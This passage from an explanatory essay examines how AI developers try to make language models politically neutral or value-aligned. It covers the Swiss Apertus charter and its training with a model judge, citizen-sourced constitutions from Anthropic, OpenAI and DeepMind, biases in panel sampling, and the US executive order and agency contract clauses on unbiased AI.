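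Some of the people who worked on Apertus knew the party data well. Caglar Gulcehre and Elliott Ash, two of the five researchers who had trained a model on candidates' comments in 2024, were advisers. Jannis Vamvas, who had helped collect smartvote comments for *X-Stance*, was a contributor. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on Apertus, cite the 2024 study when discussing controversial topics. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles instead of using party positions, and trained Apertus to give answers that another language model rated as close to the charter.

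The charter draws on values the team finds in Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, such as neutrality, consensus, federalism, multilingualism and direct democracy. Each article has three to nine numbered clauses. Most would suit a chatbot in any country, such as those requiring it to be accurate, admit uncertainty, refuse dangerous requests and say that it is an AI. The political content is mainly in Article 7, on collective decisions, and in parts of Article 3, on respectful communication.

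A developer who aligns a model with constitutional values instead of party positions does not have to set an electoral threshold, decide what to do about an extremist party or retrain the model after each election. The charter also applies to questions on which no party has taken a position. However, it contains no information about what any party wants, so a model could follow all 11 articles and still give a wrong answer about whether the Swiss People's Party (SVP) favours more federal money for schools.

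### From a controversial question to a score

The training had four steps:

1. **Sorting the requests.** Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated requests from an existing collection between 0 and 3, according to how far the answer depends on a person's ideology. A multiplication problem gets 0, a question about how communities can reduce crime gets 2, and a question about whether parents may take their children out of certain lessons gets 3. With some additions from other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial requests and 380,537 others.
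2. **Collecting answers.** Five models from Meta and Alibaba answered the controversial requests, sometimes in the role of an invented person and sometimes as a persona based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten more answers to each request.
3. **Scoring.** Qwen3-32B read the whole charter, the request and one answer, then gave the answer a number from 1 to 9. The team used the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If it put 50% on 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 6, the score was 7.1. The model then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.
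4. **Training.** The scores and rankings went into quantile reward policy optimisation, or QRPO.

QRPO turns each answer's score into a rank. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of Apertus's own ten answers gets a rank of 80%. Training then aims to make each answer more or less likely than it was at the start, depending on its rank. With the team's average setting, the cutoff is about 90%, so an answer must score at least as high as nine of the ten for training to make it more likely. Direct preference optimisation, by contrast, uses only which of two answers is better, even if both are poor. The two methods did about equally well on the small model, and QRPO did better on the large one.

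The sorting was only partly reliable. Qwen3-32B's labels matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, who were unanimous on only 52% of the items. The controversial group also mixes political questions, such as how the Russian conflict can end, with dangerous requests, such as one for help flooding online forums with misleading claims about vaccines. The same score therefore had to reward both fair answers to the political questions and refusals of the dangerous requests.

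A score also doesn't show which part of the charter decided it. The team numbered the clauses so that the judge could base its ratings on them, but at the end of the instruction they told it not to think or explain and to reply with only the rating.

### A Chinese model judges Swiss values

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, warns in the slides of his talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* against leaving AI to foreign companies because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". By that reasoning, the choice of judge matters too, and Alibaba has some influence over Apertus, since its model sorted the requests, wrote some of the candidate answers and then judged them. Schlag's slides mention diverse open models as judges, but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B for the charter scores.

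The influence may be small, because the judge was given the charter and most of the charter's clauses have nothing to do with China. The judge, Qwen3-32B, also did fairly well on SwitzerlandQA, the team's multiple-choice test of Swiss geography, history, daily life, politics and insurance. It scored 66.5%, while the two Apertus models scored 62.1% and 60.2% before alignment.

But the charter's principles are general, so the judge has to interpret them. Under the charter, the AI should avoid taking sides too soon. If a user asks whether Taiwan is a country, one judge might treat a short account of both positions as neutral, while another might prefer an answer that avoids the subject, and both could cite that same clause.

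Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, for example with wrong dates, contradictions or typos. They then checked whether the scores fell in the same order. This shows that the judge can distinguish a careful answer from a careless one, but not whether it applies the charter as Swiss people would, because the test didn't vary the answers' political content.

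A better test would have Qwen, judges from other countries, and Swiss people from different parties and language regions score the same answers. If the judges' rankings differed no more on Taiwan or Tibet than on Swiss pensions, Qwen's origin would probably not matter. The team could also train identical copies of Apertus with different judges and compare the copies' answers. A limited comparison of this kind exists for the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's win rate for following the charter was 73.2% when it criticised its own answers and 67.4% when a newer Qwen model did. The team chose Qwen anyway because self-criticism made the model worse at mathematics. The choice of judge therefore has a measurable effect, but this comparison doesn't show whether that effect is political.

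A judge may also favour its own writing. For other training data, Xu and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rate answers from 24 models, including itself. Its answers were the preferred ones in 21.6% of the pairs, and the team says it can't rule out self-preference. The model may have written the best answers, but a judge from outside the group would have settled whether it did.

Party bias needs a separate check. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) offers a method in which a language model rates the same argument several times, each time under a different speaker's name. An argument for loosening the debt brake, Switzerland's constitutional limit on deficits, scored 0.65 whether it was attributed to the Social Democrats' co-president or to a former SVP minister. An argument for nuclear power scored 0.72 with no speaker named, 0.65 when attributed to a Green politician, and 0.58 when attributed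 to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The lower ratings may reflect the mismatch between speaker and argument rather than dislike of the speaker. Either way, a judge scoring texts against the charter should ignore the speaker's name.

### What the survey of 163 residents shows

The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The participants read each article in full and said how far chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers, and say the results gave them confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The table shows five of the 11 articles.

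| Article | Yes | Neutral or unsure | No | Agreement without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing harm | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 91.4% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 87.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 94.9% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 86.0% | 9.7% | 4.3% | 93.6% |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 88.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 92.6% |

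The 11 agreement rates in the table average 96.4%, slightly below the published average. When neutral answers are counted, 90.8% of responses were yes. The percentages also fit about 185 respondents better than 163, perhaps because 163 is the number who passed an attention check. These discrepancies are small, and agreement is very high with or without the neutral answers.

It is less clear what people agreed to. Few would say that a chatbot should be inaccurate, rude or harmful, so high agreement with principles against these was almost certain. Respondents had to rate the eight clauses of Article 7 together, so somebody who liked the clause on presenting information neutrally may have said yes without wanting a chatbot that prefers gradual change. The survey also offered no alternatives, and many of the same people might have agreed that a chatbot should support bold action when a problem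 is urgent. Respondents ranked Article 7, the most political part of the charter, among the least important articles.

High overall agreement can hide opposition concentrated in one group. The 4.9% who rejected Article 7 were about nine people. If they came from all parties, the article has wide support. But if the sample included only 15 SVP voters, most of those voters could have rejected it. The published results are not broken down by party or language region, so they cannot show which is the case. An American project that had members of the public write principles for a model did check for disagreement between groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) lists two statements that the project left out because opinion groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

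The survey left out people who don't join paid studies, and a university laboratory probably reaches many students. It was open to residents, so it could include foreign nationals, which is an advantage over a parliament. But participants could only approve or reject a finished text. A more informative survey would show people two answers to a real question, such as whether the federal government should fund childcare, and ask which one a chatbot should give. If supporters of every party tended to choose the answer with the higher charter score, the claim of shared values would be much stronger.

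### Common ground or party positions?

Four of the charter's clauses matter most for politics. The AI should build consensus "rather than promoting winner-take-all outcomes" (7.1), prefer local and decentralised solutions (7.5), and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts" (7.6). It should also distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking contested partisan positions (3.8).

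These clauses can reasonably be called common ground in Switzerland. The four largest parties govern together, and the cantons run the schools and the police. The constitution, approved by voters in 1999, requires the state to observe subsidiarity, the principle that higher levels of government should leave to lower levels what they can do themselves. Amending it takes a majority of both voters and cantons, so its values have broader support than any party's programme. A party can want lower taxes or less immigration and still accept these rules. The clauses also seem to cover how a country should reach decisions while leaving the decisions themselves open.

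That last point becomes doubtful when a judge applies the clauses to actual answers. In the earlier education example, the FDP left schools to the cantons and some other parties did not. An answer that leaves schools to the cantons follows clause 7.5, and one that calls for a national programme goes against it. A judge that took the clause literally would score the first answer higher, even though the parties disagree on this issue.

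Clause 7.6 favours careful steps, which puts any party that wants fast change at a disadvantage, whether the Greens on climate or the SVP on immigration. In 2014 the SVP's proposal for immigration quotas narrowly won with 50.3% of the vote, although it conflicted with Switzerland's agreement with the European Union on free movement. The shift was abrupt, but it came through direct democracy, one of the traditions the charter is meant to respect. The clause also favours people who are fairly content with present policy, and they are more likely to support parties in the centre.

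Another risk of the preference for consensus is that a judge looking for agreement might have liked ChatGPT's false consensus on school vouchers. Other clauses count against such a summary, because under the charter the AI should also put accuracy first and admit openly when values conflict. The verdict would then depend on how the judge weighs the clauses.

Almost everyone would accept clause 3.8, but people disagree about what counts as a fundamental right. The Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of religion, but it has also banned new minarets since a 2009 popular vote on a proposal launched by politicians from the SVP and the small Christian party EDU. If a user asks whether the ban is fair, the model could defend religious freedom or decline to take a partisan position, and either response would follow the clause.

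The clauses can also conflict with one another. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton, refused women the vote in cantonal affairs as late as April 1990, and the Federal Supreme Court overruled them that November. A chatbot that preferred local solutions and gradual change would have sided with the canton, and one that defended fundamental rights would have sided with the court. Women's suffrage was then a partisan position in that canton, though hardly anyone would call it one today.

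On balance, clause 7.1 is common ground if it governs how a chatbot discusses politics, for instance by looking for what two opponents both accept. Clauses 7.5 and 7.6 go further because they require the AI to prefer certain kinds of policy, which on many issues means siding with some parties against others. Different wording could avoid this by having the AI state which level of government is now responsible, who wants to change that, and how far a proposal departs from current law.

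### Version 1.5 and the promised revision

Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported three months after the release that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The charter includes a principle against reinforcing harmful stereotypes about groups, but this was evidently not enough to prevent them. One possible reason is that the charter scores covered only requests classed as controversial. A request for a short story about a nurse and a surgeon is not controversial, but the story can still contain a stereotype.

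Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter. Public AI, which offers the model to users around the world, gives no reason for the change. The new name implies less about the country, which suits a model that people also use abroad. It also fits Schlag's slides, in which the charter "reflects our current view" of how AI models ought to behave, a more modest claim than that it reflects a country's shared values.

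The charter's part in the training changed more than its name did:

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used for charter training | 72,698 controversial requests | 8,354 safety requests |
| Judge | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| What the judge produces | A score from 1 to 9 and a ranking | Written advice |
| Models trained this way | Small and large | Small only |
| Standard instructions to the chatbot | Include a summary of the charter | Do not mention the charter |

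In the new method, the judge reads an answer and explains how the answer could follow the charter more closely. Apertus then receives the request with this advice added, which changes how probable it finds each word of its original answer. Training moves the model towards giving those same probabilities without the advice. The large model was released without this stage because it had become worse at mathematics in trials. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into word parts.

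Public AI says that version 1.5 follows the charter more strongly. This can be true even of the large model, which its main chat service runs, because the team had trained both models for general qualities such as helpfulness before the charter stage, and this alone raised their charter alignment by more than 21 points. When the team repeated the charter stage on the large model with the setting corrected, it added only 2.4%. The measure therefore seems to capture mostly whether an answer is good in general, and a high score is weak evidence that a model reflects consensus, federalism or gradual change.

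It is still unclear whether the charter has shifted Apertus's political answers, but this is easy to study because the team has published the small model from before and after the charter stage. Anyone could ask both versions smartvote's questions on federal and cantonal powers and see whether the later one's answers favor local solutions more often.

In 2025 the team said it planned to open the charter to a "democratized process" with broad participation. This does not seem to have happened by early December 2026. Xu and colleagues still refer to the 2025 report for the charter's text, and the developers' announcement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, does not mention the charter. The team could still open the process for the next major version, which is due in 2027 according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

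The delay matters because the charter's authority depends on more than its content. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models lacks an "essential connection to a political community". The Swiss charter has a somewhat stronger claim to such a connection, since public universities wrote it and started from their country's constitution. But voters approved that constitution as rules for the state, and no parliament or popular vote has confirmed the researchers' interpretation of what it implies for a chatbot.

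A revision could leave some disagreements unresolved. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that uses Denmark as its example, suggests giving each provision of a national charter one of three labels. A provision is "settled" if nobody has a serious objection after discussion. It is "contested" if informed people still disagree, the dissenters form a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and evidence could not resolve the disagreement. For contested provisions, the charter prints the minority's wording next to the majority's, with equal standing, and the same body drafts both so that the minority's version is not worse written. A provision is "underdetermined" if the charter deliberately leaves the matter to those who use the model, for example where two countries' laws conflict.

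The Swiss charter's clauses on preventing harm would probably be settled, but clause 7.5 looks contested. A minority version of it might require the AI to give equal weight to national solutions where cantonal differences leave people with unequal services. Beltoft and colleagues don't specify what a model should do with two versions. It could present both, or use the majority's wording by default and let an operator choose the other. Party positions would be useful even to a team that doesn't want to train on them. If smartvote data show that whole parties reject a preference stated in a clause, the disagreement clearly comes from a group.

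Apertus can also look up party positions in outside sources when it answers. According to EPFL, the Basel news site Bajour has built a tool on Apertus that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts and traces how politicians' positions have changed. Such a tool needs a model that keeps strictly to its sources. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.5 still lags behind commercial models at this.

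## Principles written by citizens instead of parties

The Swiss researchers wrote their charter before asking residents about it. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, did the reverse in 2023. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, without involving parties or legislatures. It then trained a model on the most widely supported rules.

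### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe six steps:

1. **Recruiting.** A survey company found 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The team accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because others had sent in confused statements during a trial.
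2. **Proposing and voting.** Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The team supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.
3. **Moderating.** The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, off topic or technically impossible to follow. This left 275.
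4. **Selecting.** A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the team kept the statements that both groups supported.
5. **Rewriting.** The team merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles.
6. **Training.** Anthropic trained one model on this list and another on its own list of 58 principles, and kept everything else the same.

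The fourth step does the work of an election. For each statement *s*, the team multiplied the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it:

consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to make the list. The team chose that cutoff so that the list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, which made the training more likely to work. If both groups supported a statement equally, it needed support from slightly more than 85% of each. The larger group had about 65% of the participants. If 98% of that group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, 78% of all participants would agree, but the statement would score only 0.39 and fail.

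The larger group cannot win by outvoting the smaller one, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the process does not protect people who are a minority in both groups. If 10% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

The result also depends on how many groups the program finds. With ten groups, one for each party in the Swiss National Council, a statement would need about 97% support in every group to reach the same cutoff.

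### What changed in the model, and what Anthropic kept

About half the concepts on the public's list also appeared on Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. One principle is to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which is close to Overton pluralism, although it doesn't define the sides. Another is to choose the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs". The two principles could conflict if a user asks what the AfD wants, and the team left the model to resolve such conflicts.

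The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories tested. Its political leaning was almost the same as the other model's. Anthropic's 2023 post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that both models' answers to opinion polls were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, but it answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.

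These differences are consistent with the public's list, but the team had no direct way to measure whether the model followed it. Both models were also trained on the same requests, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

The website had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, on respect for disability rights. Fortune (2026) reported that the company replaced its list of principles with a detailed new constitution in January 2026. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules from the public, but it gave the public no power to make the company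 use them.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

People who all want a balanced chatbot may still prefer different answers about rent control. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four answers to each request, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

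The people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company's rules therefore matched public opinion least well on some of the subjects where political representation matters.

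OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants supported letting models write tailored political content, but OpenAI declined. The company explains that participants were judging single answers, not necessarily considering wider risks such as large-scale targeted persuasion. This concern is reasonable, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive. The participants could only advise, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

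The project also focused on preferences the participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults based on different values. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Group statements drafted by a model

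A team at Google DeepMind used a language model to look for agreement on policy itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

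The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but it suggests that a model can summarise a political disagreement at least as well as the human mediators in the study. It does not settle whether a chatbot should give such statements to its users. Supporters of all three parties in the earlier inheritance tax example might accept a statement that taxes should be fair and that families should be able to keep their homes. But it would leave out the main dispute, whether to have the tax, and Mouffe would object that it hides the losing side. The participants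 also read and criticised drafts before converging, and a user who receives only the final statement misses that exchange. A chatbot could avoid this by presenting the original opinions and criticisms along with the statement.

### Who takes part

A panel can represent a population only if its members resemble that population politically, and online recruitment makes this difficult. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, one of the two sources the Swiss team used for its charter survey. Each participant rated the toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities of five chatbot answers to gender-related requests. The researchers aimed for a politically balanced sample, but 54% of participants described themselves as liberal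 or rather liberal and 19% as conservative or rather conservative.

The gap was large among the German participants. The team collected the data between September 2024 and January 2025, just before the federal election, and 468 people named a German party or chose "other". The next table compares five parties' shares of this group with their shares of the vote. The last column gives the weight each supporter would need for the sample to match the election.

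| Party | Participants | Share of sample | Share of 2025 vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 28 | 6.0% | 20.8% | 3.5 |
| CDU/CSU | 56 | 12.0% | 28.5% | 2.4 |
| SPD | 66 | 14.1% | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| The Left | 65 | 13.9% | 8.8% | 0.6 |
| Greens | 135 | 28.8% | 11.6% | 0.4 |

(Without the 79 people who chose "other", the AfD's share would be 7%, that of the CDU/CSU 14% and that of the Greens 35%.)

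The AfD and the CDU/CSU together won 49% of the vote, but their supporters make up 18% of the sample. A model trained on these ratings would learn from nearly five Green supporters for every AfD supporter, although the AfD won far more votes than the Greens.

Reweighting can correct the proportions. Each person's weight is their party's share of the vote divided by its share of the sample, so an AfD supporter would count almost nine times as much as a Green supporter. The correction makes the results less precise, because they now depend heavily on a few people. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

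*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is each participant's weight. With weights for all the parties, the 468 participants give about as much precision as 264 would in a sample that needed no weighting.

Weighting cannot add the opinions of people who did not take part. The AfD's voters would still be represented by 28 people, and if half of them liked an answer, the estimate for all AfD voters would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Those 28 may also be unusual. Only 4% of all participants were 60 or over, so the sample probably contains hardly any pensioners who vote for the AfD. If the AfD supporters in the sample are younger and spend more time online than most AfD voters, giving them more weight exaggerates that difference. Recruiting more people from the missing groups would fix this, but it costs more than reweighting.

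Reweighting also needs a target, and the one used in the table comes from an election. The reweighted panel therefore takes its political proportions from the parties it was supposed to bypass. Election results provide no target for people who cannot vote.

The imbalance can affect a model, though the measured effect was small. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving an answer a better rating for emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. People in the same camp also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Balancing a panel by political camp therefore leaves most of the disagreement inside each camp, and averaging the ratings can still hide it.

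### What a search for agreement leaves out

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project kept widely shared principles, and OpenAI focused on widely shared preferences. Selecting for agreement in this way could remove the disagreement that pluralism is meant to protect.

The researchers had marked eight of the 21 opening statements in the American project as potentially controversial. These included the two rejected statements about individual liberty and the common good, as well as statements about protecting free speech even when it offends, putting marginalised communities first, correcting historical injustices and supporting democracy. Only one of the eight, a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart among the 75 final principles, compared with about ten of the other 13.

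Huang and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest from the votes that public participation could overcome partisan divides. The median statement scored 0.25 for polarisation, on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when equal numbers agree and disagree. But participants were mostly voting on whether a chatbot should be honest, kind or harmless. None of the 75 principles takes a side on taxes, immigration or abortion, so support for them isn't evidence that Americans agree about politics. The survey on the Swiss charter had the same weakness.

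Ali and colleagues tested what happens when developers discard disagreement. They trained models to be less toxic, using the same ratings in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's opinion | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

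The last result is weaker evidence against requiring consensus than it looks, because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which probably left this model with far less data to learn from. The comparison between average and majority ratings is more informative. Both methods reduce an answer's ratings to a single value, but an average still reflects the raters in the minority, and it worked better. The experiment only suggests that the same may hold for politics, though, because toxicity is not a political position and another language model scored the results.

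Searching for agreement is reasonable for rules that apply to every user, because a model can't both lie and tell the truth. A shared rule can also protect disagreement, as the principle about reflecting all sides does. But it would be a mistake to treat the agreed principles as a summary of what people think about politics, because they leave out the contested statements. Those statements and each group's votes on them remain in the published data, and a developer could keep them as majority and minority versions, as Beltoft and colleagues propose for national charters.

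Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and training on the more popular ones more often. This would keep minority views on the list, but the model's answers might not reflect them. A model trained on statements about both liberty and the common good might learn a compromise between the two instead of learning to explain both.

### Panels and parties as sources of authority

A citizens' panel has two advantages over a parliament. It can decide one issue at a time, and it can include residents who cannot vote, such as foreign nationals and most 16-year-olds.

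A properly drawn sample of 1,000 people can estimate a population's opinion to within about three percentage points, so the panel's small size is less of a weakness than it seems. But accuracy doesn't give it the authority of a parliament. Millions of people choose a parliament, and anyone entitled to vote can take part, whereas nobody can volunteer for a panel that selects its own members, or vote it out after a bad decision. The American project also excluded people who had not been following AI, although its rules might affect them too.

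Parties also have to fit their policies together. If a party promises lower taxes and free childcare, its opponents will ask how it plans to pay for both. Participants in the OpenAI study judged each behaviour on its own, as the company admits, and those in the American project voted on statements one at a time without discussing them. A panel that met for several weekends and heard from experts could deal with such trade-offs, but it would be slower and more expensive than an online vote.

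The companies' panels also had a weakness that a better sample would not fix. The organisers chose the participants and the opening statements or requests, and the companies decided what to do with the results. Peter and Devlin call this kind of participation consultative. They cite a warning by Young and colleagues that it can give large companies "a degree of political legitimacy" while they keep control.

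Ireland shows how a citizens' panel can have more influence while leaving the decision to parliament and the voters. Starting in 2016, a panel of 99 randomly selected citizens discussed the country's near-total ban on abortion, a subject that the main parties had long avoided. They recommended liberalising the law. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018.

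A similar division of labour could work for chatbots. The parties would supply their own positions, which they know better than a panel of residents would. The panel, selected at random, would propose rules for presenting those positions, such as when to mention a party without seats and how to correct a false claim. A legislature would have to accept the proposals or explain publicly why it rejected them. The panel would be most useful in proposing which parties to include, because its members, unlike the parties in parliament, would not lose seats if a new competitor became better known.

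## The United States' demand for neutral models and the companies' tests

The United States government wants the language models it buys to take no political side. A single neutral stance is the main alternative to the parliamentary proposal. It doesn't require anyone to list parties, divide up an answer or recruit a panel, but someone still has to define neutrality. The White House, federal agencies, AI companies and researchers have all tried, and a model can meet one of their definitions while failing another.

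### The executive order of July 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under its official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", has two parts:

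1. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).
2. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

Because the second part says "intentionally", a model that picks up a leaning from its training text, as Ceron and colleagues' results suggest can happen, would not break the rule. The exception for judgments that users can find is also broad. Vendors may comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions, its specifications or its test results, so a developer could argue that a model with an openly stated leaning is neutral under the order.

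The first part of the order names only one ideology, DEI. Its description of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order gives three examples of biased AI. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other groups. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

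The first two are faults by almost any definition, since one is inaccurate and the other treats groups unequally. But Americans disagree about how far systemic racism explains inequality, so an order that treats the concept itself as bias favors one side. None of the examples involves a right-wing slant.

### From the order to the contracts

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office, under its director, Vought, issued instructions for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the order's definition of neutrality but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They also had to give employees a way to report answers that break the principles.

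Every vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. For some uses, an agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests. Vendors must comply to be paid. A vendor that refuses to correct a fault can lose the contract and, under the order, must pay to remove the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

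Vought set no score that a model must reach, so each agency had to turn the principles into contract terms itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which makes purchases for much of the government, changed its terms twice. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the March and June drafts in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the June draft, partly over the "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) covers the version now in use. The Energy Department wrote its own clause, which is attached to its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

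| 2026 | Agency | Main terms on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March | GSA, first draft | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example; no chance to correct a fault before termination |
| May | Energy Department | By default, the model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" |
| June | GSA, second draft | Reference to DEI removed; written notice and a chance to correct the fault |
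| October | GSA, clause in use | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; the ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The Energy Department's clause is much stricter than the order because it covers unintended leanings. The vendor has to test for bias, for example with pairs of opposed requests. The department can also identify bias itself, and it can withhold payment if the vendor doesn't fix it. Taken literally, the clause also conflicts with truth-seeking, because stating that human activity warms the climate disfavours the viewpoint that it doesn't.

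GSA, by contrast, now asks vendors mainly for accuracy. But it can suspend a model at any time, and "unsolicited ideological content" could mean an unrequested lecture on racism or a single sentence about racism in a summary of American history. A company that sells one model to both agencies has to satisfy both agencies' definitions.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that states compliance is mandatory and provides template contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's branches can adapt this language to the context and risk of each purchase, so there will probably be further versions of it.

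### A buyer's terms and a government's definition

The case for the order starts with a buyer's right to specify what it buys. A government also has a particular reason to want neutrality, because its agencies serve citizens of every party. It would be as improper for a tax office's chatbot to explain deductions more helpfully to Democrats than to Republicans as it would be for a clerk. The order formally covers only purchasing, and in it the government claims to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order's defenders can add that the president, unlike the companies, was elected.

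The objection is that the government then decides what counts as neutral. A week after the signing, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make information online worse, because companies would lose contracts if their models did not fit the government's definition. The order could easily affect the models the public uses too, since it is cheaper to maintain one model than separate versions for agencies and everyone else. Trump seemed to want this, as he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

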